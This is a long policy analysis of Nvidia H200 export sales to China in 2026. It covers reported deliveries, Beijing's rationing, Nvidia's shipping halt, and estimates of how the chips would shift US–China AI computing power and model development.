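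The American government was also slow at first. In February the State Department pushed for tighter conditions and a national security review before customers received licences. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had still delivered nothing. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. He was including Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

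By then Beijing was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report from *The Information* that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. The report said the total might be under 200,000, which is less than half of the 400,000 that Beijing had reportedly authorized earlier. Either the government had become stricter or at least one of the reports was wrong.

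The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000. About ten companies were cleared, so the total would be at most about a million chips, half of what buyers had reportedly ordered. The NDRC was approving each purchase separately, and regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland.

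Chips are easier to store in Hong Kong than to run there. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so half a million of them, roughly the number Nvidia was reportedly holding for Chinese customers, would need up to 350 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Tom's Hardware says the city lacks the power for them. A large allowance in Hong Kong was therefore much less useful to Chinese AI companies than the same number of chips at home.

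In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. According to AsiaOne, which carried the story, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. This is the same number as in August, so ByteDance and Tencent may have received few or no more since then. Small quantities had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes.

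| When reported | What the number counts | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Orders from Chinese companies | A little over 2 million |
| Early 2026 | Purchases Beijing had authorized for three companies | 400,000 |
| July | Total purchases Beijing might approve | Under 200,000 |
| August | American allowance for each company | Up to 100,000 |
| August | Deliveries to the mainland for ByteDance and Tencent | About 10,000 each |
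| November | Stock in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| November | Chips obtained by each of several large companies | About 10,000 |

If "several" means three to five companies, together they had 30,000 to 50,000 H200s, or roughly 2 percent of the reported orders. Prices suggest that they wanted many more. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan (roughly $110,000) per chip, including the rest of the server. These prices come from one person familiar with the market and may not be typical, but they cast doubt on the claim that China had enough chips.

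Nvidia's accounts suggest somewhat larger sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Assuming a price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. The reported deliveries to large internet companies would account for perhaps half of these. The rest could be chips that Chinese companies had bought but were keeping in Hong Kong, or deliveries that journalists missed. Some of the revenue could also have come from H20s, which are Hopper products.

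The $2.4 billion can't cover most of the stock in Hong Kong, because 600,000 chips would then have cost only $4,000 each. Nvidia probably didn't sell most of them earlier either, since in mid-July Kessler called shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong trivial. Unless the estimate of the stock is far too high, Nvidia probably hasn't completed the sale of most of these chips.

### Nvidia stops shipping

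On 17 November 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January. The forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. This assumption alone is weak evidence about future sales, because Nvidia had assumed the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion of these products in China during the quarter that forecast covered. The company seems to leave China out when it can't predict what the US and Chinese governments will do.

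Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, went further on the earnings call, saying that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. The company had therefore stopped shipments and was not just being cautious in its forecast. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, but Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) treats her announcement as the end of the H200 arrangement.

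The January rule still lets officials approve H200 sales case by case, so the halt was not a legal ban. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, writes that Nvidia stopped although it had permission to sell. The new American restrictions issued that week mainly concerned data centres in other countries.

The simplest explanation is that Nvidia had no reason to send more chips while about 600,000 were already waiting in Hong Kong. If so, shipments could resume soon after Beijing opened the border. Alternatively, the company may have wanted to avoid trouble in Washington. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales for months, resigned on 12 November. On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes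 in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The changes at Nvidia may make it more careful about China, but it is too early to assume the company has given up that market, because Huang has since returned and in April he called giving it up "a disservice to our country".

### Bargaining or a preference for Chinese chips

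American analysts disagree about why Beijing held back. McGuire, who opposes the sales, thinks China is turning down one offer in the hope of a better one, and so would buy in quantity once the United States offered good enough terms. Sacks, who supports the sales, and Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, think China has a settled preference for its own chips, in which case even a better American chip might sell only in limited numbers.

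The events of 2025 fit McGuire's view quite well. China bought almost no H20s, and within months Trump offered the much stronger H200. Beijing may not have planned this, and Huang's lobbying could also explain Trump's decision, but Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that refusing chips had led to a better offer. They also left themselves able to accept the chips later, since their private instructions were easy to change and the H200s were piling up just across the border.

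Holding out brought China much less in 2026. Nearly a year after the H200 announcement, the United States had not offered a stronger data-centre chip and was tightening its rules on renting chips abroad. None of the reports on the approvals mentions a specific Chinese demand in return for letting the chips in. There may have been one, since such talks are usually private, but by November the tactic was badly harming Chinese companies and had brought no visible gain.

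Beijing's rules on how companies could use the chips are better evidence that it preferred Chinese chips. Officials allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, and steered companies to Chinese chips for inference. Beijing would have good reason to make this distinction if it wanted to save as much of the market as possible for its own chipmakers, but little reason if it only wanted a better offer. According to Wang and Delach, Beijing was also subsidizing the industry with as much as $70 billion, and it considered requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order.

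Chinese companies don't seem to share this preference. In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than three million RTX PRO 5500s on order. These are Nvidia workstation cards weak enough to comply with the export rules. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts the price at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders exceeded six million, although Nvidia reportedly expected to make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. One source said that buyers might receive only 5 to 10 percent of their orders. Customers who expect such cuts have a reason to order more than they need, so the six million probably overstates demand. But even 5 percent would be 300,000 cards, and companies satisfied with Chinese chips would be unlikely to order Nvidia's.

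Beijing's treatment of these cards could also help settle the disagreement. They don't need the kind of licence the H200 does, but they are still American products, which Washington could cut off as it did the H20. If Beijing lets in several hundred thousand of them, its preference for Chinese chips is probably weaker than it appears from the H200 numbers, while holding them at the border too would strengthen Sacks and Feldgoise's case.

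For now, the most likely explanation is that Beijing prefers Chinese chips but makes exceptions where they are not good enough. Bargaining may affect how generous the exceptions are. The government was rationing the H200, which Chinese companies badly wanted, so Sacks was only partly right when he said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was "rejecting" it.

The small deliveries of 2026 are a poor guide to later years because Beijing could relax its rationing at any time, for example if Chinese chipmakers fell behind schedule or relations with Washington improved. If Beijing approved only the H200s stocked in Hong Kong, mainland companies would get at least twelve times as many as the large internet companies had reportedly received by November. The United States could do little to stop those chips because they have already left its territory.

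## How much computing power the sales would add

A company that can't buy the fastest chip can link a larger number of slower ones, though it also has to pay for more servers, cables and electricity. An older chip's cost per unit of performance therefore matters more than its speed.

### The H200 against newer chips

The H200 decision cut the best-chip gap from 23.6 to 3.5 times, but it had a smaller effect on the gap in TPP per dollar. The H20 costs less than a quarter as much as the B300, so Del Sozzo and colleagues put that gap at only 5.2 times before the decision, which cut it to 2.6 times. On the same budget, a Chinese company could buy twice as much processing power as before. Neither gap depends on the number of chips sold, so both would be the same even if Nvidia sold a single H200.

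Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that such gaps last. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, but the industry still spread to the United States and continental Europe. But a spinning machine is far easier to copy than a modern chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

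IFP compared the cost of whole clusters, using rental prices as a guide to what the servers cost to buy. Its figures are for servers with eight chips each:

| | H200 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 16 quadrillion | 36 quadrillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | Not available | 108 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 38.4 TB/s | 64 TB/s |
| Rental price per hour | $22.58 | $41.24 |
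| Maximum power | 10.2 kW | 15.1 kW |

To match one B300 server on 8-bit arithmetic, a company needs 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers. IFP attributes 71 percent of the cost of a B300 cluster to servers, 19 percent to the network between them and 10 percent to electricity. It assumes that the network's cost depends on the number of chips. If the B300 cluster costs 100, the parts of an equally powerful H200 cluster cost:

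- Servers: 71 × 2.25 × (22.58 ÷ 41.24) = 87
- Network: 19 × 2.25 = 43
- Electricity: 10 × 2.25 × (10.2 ÷ 15.1) = 15

The total is 145. IFP's estimate of the extra cost is slightly higher, at about 50 percent, presumably because a bigger network also needs more layers of switches. More than half of the extra cost comes from the network rather than the chips. IFP expects the Chinese government to pay part of the extra cost, as it does for other strategic industries.

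If American developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, the B300 would work three times as fast, while the H200 would gain nothing. An H200 cluster would then cost between four and five times as much as a B300 cluster of equal computing power. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 256 for eight bits, and the rounding errors can spoil a model. Nvidia has trained a model with 12 billion weights in its own 4-bit format with little loss of quality, but leading models are far larger. OpenAI used 4-bit numbers for part of its GPT-OSS model and did some of the arithmetic at higher precision, so it could not use Blackwell's faster 4-bit circuits. In December 2025, the experts IFP consulted were unsure whether anyone would make pure 4-bit training work.

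The H200 looks better for inference. At the prices in the table, it offers about 10 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar than the B300. It also gets much of the benefit of 4-bit numbers, because it can store a model's weights in four bits and convert them to eight before calculating. For the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, this would cut the time needed to read the weights from about 15 milliseconds to a little over 7.

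Nvidia's own marketing suggests a much larger difference. The company advertises the GB200, a Blackwell system that links 72 chips, as delivering 30 times the H200's inference performance. IFP attributes most of this to the conditions of the test:

| Adjustment | Reason | Blackwell advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nvidia's claim, per chip | 30 times |
| Divide by 2 | Nvidia ran a 4-bit model on Blackwell and an 8-bit model on the H200 | 15 times |
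| Divide by 3.5 | The H200s had fast links only within groups of eight | 4.3 times |
| Divide by 2.5 | The H200 costs less | 1.7 times |

Nvidia's test used a large "mixture-of-experts" model, which consists of many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The parts sit on different chips, so the chips constantly exchange data, and the test also required fast answers. Slow connections reduce performance most under these conditions. IFP argues that Chinese engineers might be able to link H200s in larger groups, since Nvidia once advertised Hopper switches that could connect 256 chips. But Nvidia no longer seems to sell that system, and nobody has shown that Chinese engineers could recreate it.

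The price adjustment also favors the H200. By IFP's own figures, a B200 server, which uses the same generation of chips as the GB200, rents for only 1.6 times as much as an H200 server. Dividing by 1.6 instead of 2.5 would leave Blackwell with an advantage of 2.7 times rather than 1.7, though a GB200 system probably costs more than an ordinary B200 server. IFP's wider range is more useful than the single figure of 1.7. IFP finds the two generations about equal for small models or slow answers, but large mixture-of-experts models at normal commercial speeds cost 2.5 to 5 times as much to run on H200s in groups of eight.

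More recent evidence suggests the upper part of this range is becoming more relevant. Companies increasingly use AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The faster growth reflects better memory and better connections between chips, improvements the H200 lacks. Nvidia's 2026 output also includes Rubin chips, a newer generation than Blackwell.

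A Chinese company can't legally import a B300, however, so its alternative to the H200 is usually a Chinese chip. IFP calculates that the H200 gives 16 percent more processing power and 32 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The H200's practical advantage is probably larger. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C does only 60 percent as much work as an H100, although it has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP.

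### What the forecasts for 2026 showed

IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The lower figure is based on 8-bit performance. IFP got the higher one by assuming that about 70 percent of American capacity could use 4-bit arithmetic and would run three times as fast. This multiplies the American total by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4, which raises the ratio from 21 to about 50.

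For unlimited H200 sales, IFP's summary and the body of its analysis give different ranges. The summary says the lead would shrink to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The body gives 4.0 to 1.3 times if American companies use 4-bit arithmetic at scale, and 6.7 to 2.1 times if they "exploit" it, which describes the same case twice. A "not" has evidently dropped out of the first description. Four-bit arithmetic mainly helps the side with more Blackwell chips, so the smaller leads must be the 8-bit results:

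| American lead in chips made in 2026 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, lowest Chinese demand | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales, highest Chinese demand | 1.3 times (1.2 in the summary) | 2.1 times |

H200 sales account for only part of the fall, because IFP assumed that China would smuggle some Blackwell chips in the scenarios with sales but none in the baseline. IFP also assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on legal Blackwell chips, apart from differences in subsidy, and that Beijing would let the H200s in. Beijing did not, so these ranges are best read as estimates of how much Chinese companies might buy if neither government stopped them.

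McGuire's forecast is easier to adjust because it starts from a fixed number of chips. He assumed Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026, equal to about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia would produce that year. He put Huawei's output at just under 3 percent of Nvidia's, or 4 to 5 percent on very optimistic assumptions.

Suppose Nvidia makes 100 units of computing power and Huawei makes 3. Without exports, the rest of the world has about 33 times as much as China. If Nvidia sells 9 units to China, the rest of the world has 91 and China has 12, so the ratio falls to about 7.6. The sale takes less than a tenth of Nvidia's output but quadruples China's supply, which helps explain why supporters can call it minor and opponents can call it enormous. The sale would matter a little less if Huawei made more chips. If Huawei made 5 units, the ratio would fall from 20 to 6.5.

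Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 improve this calculation. They are in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one H100. The H200 has the same processor and differs mainly in its memory, so it also counts as one. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, a ratio of 26 to 1. McGuire's 9 percent implies that Nvidia would produce about 33 million. On Epoch's lower figure, three million H200s would be 13 percent of Nvidia's output, so each chip sold to China has more effect on the ratio than he supposed.

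| H200s delivered to China in 2026 | Where the number comes from | Ratio of Nvidia's remaining output to China's supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 26 to 1 |
| 90,000 | Roughly what Nvidia's accounts imply | 24 to 1 |
| 600,000 | Reported stock in Hong Kong | 15 to 1 |
| 1 million | Most that the reported American licences would allow | 12 to 1 |
| 2 million | Reported Chinese orders | 7 to 1 |
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario | 5 to 1 |

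The figure of 90,000 assumes that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales were all H200s at $25,000 to $30,000 each. The price is the most doubtful assumption. Epoch puts the B300 at roughly $40,000, and an H200 server rents for 55 percent as much as a B300 server, which suggests a price of about $22,000 per H200 and sales of nearly 110,000. At either price, these sales came to about 3 or 4 percent of what McGuire had assumed for the year, and Nvidia probably sold few more in other months.

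The table covers only Nvidia and Huawei, which understates the American lead. Epoch reports that Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in the whole year. But Epoch based its totals on TPP, which gives Blackwell full credit for 4-bit arithmetic. Counting 8-bit speed instead would lower the ratios by about a third.

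McGuire also estimated that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared three million H200s equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025. The largest data centres are now much bigger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts this at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. A site with 750,000 H200s would be roughly two-thirds as powerful as Colossus 2 and far more powerful than anything Huawei has built. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received would provide less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

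Delaying a sale also quickly reduces its effect. Epoch estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a million H200s delivered in late 2027 would change that year's ratio less than half as much as a million delivered in late 2026. In McGuire's own scenario, exports rise to 4.5 million H200s in 2027 but make up only 3 percent of Nvidia's output. The chips therefore become less valuable to China each month that Beijing keeps them in Hong Kong.

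### How much computing power China already has

The ratios above cover one year's new chips. Chips stay in use for several years, so the computing power available to Chinese companies also depends on the chips they have already installed, rented or smuggled in. Estimates of this total computing power vary widely, mostly because they include different things.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to include everything. It arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

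| Source of the computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

ChinaTalk compares this total with about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so Chinese companies would have access to roughly 14 percent. A colleague at ChinaTalk got nearly the same total by working backwards from how much computing power Chinese models need. The match is reassuring, but both methods are so uncertain that it is probably partly luck.

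Rented chips are the largest item and the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs, because the data centres are too far away. This seems wrong if the chips are together at one large site. They need very fast connections to each other, but an engineer in Beijing can supervise a training run in Malaysia over a slower one. The American rule on renting, in force since November 2026, may now considerably reduce the amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent.

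Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Five American companies together owned more than 70 percent, and Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling had brought China another 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world total, which raises its share to 8 or 9 percent. In October 2026, Epoch estimated from customs records that 72 percent of chips since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch's figures for China are lower than ChinaTalk's, but the two fit quite well once ChinaTalk's rented chips are left out.

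ITIF's figures imply a much smaller American lead of less than two to one, with China holding about one-quarter of global capacity and the United States 44 percent. ITIF refers to computing power in data centres generally, so its figures probably include ordinary servers that are of little use for training AI models. Epoch's ratio of about 7 to 1 is a better guide for judging sales of AI chips.

The American lead in installed chips is much smaller than the 26 to 1 lead in new ones, partly because China bought many Nvidia chips before the rules tightened and has smuggled in others since. The lead should therefore widen if sales stay small. Suppose the United States began 2026 with 72 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.4 million, and China with 10 percent, or 2 million. If American capacity grew 2.5-fold, in line with chip sales, it would reach 36 million by the end of the year.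 If China added only Huawei's output, it would have 2.88 million, and the American lead would have grown to 12.5 to 1, from about 7 to 1 at the start of the year.

Adding 90,000 H200s to China's total makes the American lead 12 to 1. Adding the 600,000 in Hong Kong makes it about 10 to 1, and two million would make it 7.4 to 1, close to where it started. The calculation is rough, since it leaves out smuggling during 2026, smaller Chinese chipmakers and any American orders that the sales delay. Still, it suggests that even two million H200s would not have reduced the existing lead in installed chips, though they would have prevented most of the increase the United States could otherwise expect.

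### Whether China has computing power to spare

ITIF argues that China does not need the H200 because it has built so many data centres in recent years that it now has a surplus of computing power. If so, extra chips would add little to what Chinese companies can do. But ITIF also says that these companies badly want the H200, and sees this as a chance to keep them on American technology. A general surplus would not produce that demand, so at most Chinese companies have too much of some kinds of computing power and too little of others.

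People in the Chinese industry say much the same. Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of a Shanghai network company, said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Speakers at the same industry conference in November said supply failed to match demand across chip models, regions and time periods. A data centre full of weak chips in a remote province can stand idle while an AI company in Beijing cannot find Nvidia chips.

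Rental prices suggest a shortage of good chips in China. In the region around Beijing, the monthly rent for an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 yuan in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). That is almost 50 percent in five months, a large increase for a chip that came out in 2022. The report also cites analysts who expect Chinese demand to grow more than three times as fast as supply. The rents are better evidence than this forecast, because the report promotes the shares of companies that rent out chips.

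Nuying Huang (2026), in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*, describes an analysis in which restricted access to high-end chips is the most critical cost burden for Chinese AI. Black-market prices for racks of B300s had reached $2.8 million by November, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Downing also links the chip shortage to Nvidia's own policy of telling its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese, which left less computing power for Chinese companies to rent.

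Better use of existing chips could still replace some imports. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, by ChinaTalk's count. Raising the share of time they are in use by five percentage points would add as much computing power as 90,000 H200s running constantly, which is about the number Nvidia sold in 2026. Some of that gain would come from chips unsuited to training, so it wouldn't fully substitute for imported H200s. The two million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered would provide more computing power than all the existing chips combined, so better scheduling alone couldn't make up for them.

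### Whether electricity is the real limit

ITIF also argues that electricity, not the supply of chips, now limits AI progress. It cites Jensen Huang and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who have both said so. It adds that China may have an advantage because it has built so many power plants and transmission lines that it expects to have more electricity than its data centres need.

If American companies have chips they can't plug in, that is a better reason to worry about the American power grid than to sell chips to China. Another chip would do little for those companies, but a country with plenty of electricity and too few chips could use it at once. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes China's position in roughly these terms. It rates China ahead in energy, and the G7 countries and their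 partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. An H200 sale would give China more of the chips it lacks.

The claim about chips may also be out of date for the United States. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chip production had begun to limit the construction of AI data centres. Demand had exceeded manufacturers' forecasts, and new factories take years to build. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of Nvidia servers in recent weeks, so the shortage may be easing. But unsold servers elsewhere don't relieve a shortage in China if Chinese companies can't import or rent them.

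Cheap and plentiful electricity helps China get by with less efficient chips. Huawei's Horinger data centre needs 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. An H200 in one of IFP's servers needs about 1.3 kilowatts, and a B300 server needs only 0.8 kilowatts for the same 8-bit performance. The comparison is rough because Horinger's figure includes equipment other than the servers, but Huawei's chips clearly use much more power for the same work. Spare electricity can make up for this inefficiency, but China still has to make the chips, and Epoch expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's production for the next few years.

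If ITIF is right about China's power supply, electricity would not stop China from running three million imported H200s on the mainland either. The chips would fill 375,000 servers and draw up to 3.8 gigawatts, not counting cooling, which is more than 20 times what Horinger uses. Companies would need time to build the data centres.

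## What more computing power would do for Chinese AI companies

A Chinese company with more H200s could train larger models, run more experiments before each big training run, and serve more customers. Phillips-Robins argues that a national lead in computing power compounds because more chips lead to better products, better products bring in more revenue, and companies can put that revenue into research. The evidence that more chips would help is fairly good for training and serving customers, but very thin for experiments, which may be the largest use of computing power.

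### Training larger models

Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each weight the model uses and each token of text it learns from. Two of the six produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weight. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for its largest model, V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens:

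6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro on H200s would take about 8 million chip-hours, judging by an older DeepSeek model, V3. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have much the same processor as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so each H800 did about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The figure for V4-Pro assumes that H200s would work at the same rate.

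| Model | Estimated operations in training | Time on 10,000 H200s | Time on 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Almost 5 years | 6 months |

The smaller cluster matches what ByteDance and Tencent had each reportedly received by August 2026, and the larger matches the most that their American licences reportedly allowed. Real training would take longer, because large clusters waste more time. Epoch AI also calls its estimates for the two American models speculative. Still, the small deliveries of 2026 were enough to train a model the size of DeepSeek's, though a company would need roughly its full allowance to attempt what xAI did in 2025.

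It is less clear how much better such a model would be. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Grok 4 scored 147 and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 145, though Grok 4 used about 120 times as much computing power. Epoch AI finds that the best American scores have been rising by 14 points a year, so Grok 4's lead equaled about two months of progress. GPT-5 used 16 times as much computing power as Kimi K2 Thinking and led it by five points, or about four months. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three to four months after the other two and could use newer methods, but companies clearly get very different results from the same amount of computing power.

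Evidence from within a single company is more useful because the staff and methods change less. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model kept improving as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It also says that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (computing operations). DeepSeek planned to fix this by using more computing power for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

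McGuire cites this paper as a case of DeepSeek naming access to computing power as its single biggest constraint. But the paper lists three weaknesses and attributes only one, the gap in knowledge, to a lack of computing power. The other two are that the model needs long answers to match its rivals and does worse on complex tasks. More computing power might help with both, but DeepSeek also proposed better training methods.

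DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with almost three times as much computing power as it used for V3 sixteen months earlier. McGuire says the computing power used in the largest training runs multiplies by 4.2 each year, which would be almost seven times over the same period. DeepSeek's training runs were therefore growing but falling further behind the largest ones.

### Running more experiments

Developers test new designs on small models before committing to a large one. A test that used 1 percent of V4-Pro's computing power would take about 80,000 chip-hours, so a company could run three a day on 10,000 H200s or thirty a day on 100,000.

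Phillips-Robins points out that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. This is good evidence that a leading developer thought experiments were worth the money, though it is only weak evidence of how much those experiments improved its models. Ten times as many experiments would probably bring much less than ten times the progress, since researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first, and a Chinese company can also read what others have published. But if Chinese companies have to split their chips between research and customers, they may well cut experiments, and outsiders could not easily tell.

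### Serving customers

A shortage of chips can make a product worse even after the company has trained a good model. DeepSeek made a variant of V3.2, called Speciale, that reasons at greater length. On the programming contest site Codeforces, Speciale reached a rating of 2,701, compared with 2,386 for the ordinary version and 2,708 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But it used 77,000 tokens per problem, 3.5 times as many as Gemini. DeepSeek trained the ordinary version to keep its answers shorter because of the cost and delay. A company with few chips has to make this trade-off sooner than others do.

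Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology site, describes complaints about usage limits after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot cut its price per token by about a third, but some subscribers paying 199 yuan a month complained that they had nearly used up their allowance after a few complex tasks. One developer estimated that the old 699-yuan plan had provided almost twice as much use as the new one at the same price. The author also recalls a Moonshot co-founder turning away business customers in 2024 because the company didn't have enough computing power. But the author concedes that subscription limits depend on pricing as well as chips, so the complaints don't show how short of chips Moonshot is now.

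A company can avoid part of this problem by publishing its model's weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, so that other companies can run the model on their own chips. But those companies then earn much of the money from serving it, which weakens the link in Phillips-Robins's argument between better products and more revenue.

The last link, from revenue back to more computing power, is also weak in China, because companies with money often can't buy the chips they want. McGuire estimates that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and thinks the lack of chips was the main reason. Chinese companies may also have had less money or expected lower profits. If McGuire is right, though, large H200 sales would do more than add computing power once, because Chinese companies could also spend later revenue on more chips.

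### What developers expect to lose without foreign chips

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. Moonshot expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses access to rented computing power overseas, according to people familiar with the matter.

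Suppose each new model from a Chinese company starts four months behind the best American one and falls further behind until the company's next release. With a release every six months, the gap would range from four to ten months and average seven. With a release every year, it would reach sixteen months and average ten. Doubling the interval would add about three months to the average gap, or less if other Chinese companies released good models in between.

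Moonshot's estimate is a forecast from anonymous sources that assumes a complete cut-off. The November rule on renting still allows small rentals, so Moonshot may not lose everything. H200s in mainland China could also replace some of what it rents abroad. The estimate is most useful as a sign of how much a leading Chinese company still depends on foreign chips. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips because its next model would be much larger than Kimi K3.

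Z.ai, another leading developer, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion weights in November and missed the date. One source told The Business Times that the new limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027. But the source blamed part of the existing delay on American companies, which had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model with 750 billion weights and says a new design lets this model match others three to four times its size.

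### Which chips trained the leading models

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The hardware behind Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is less certain. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) adds that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Kratsios did not publish proof.

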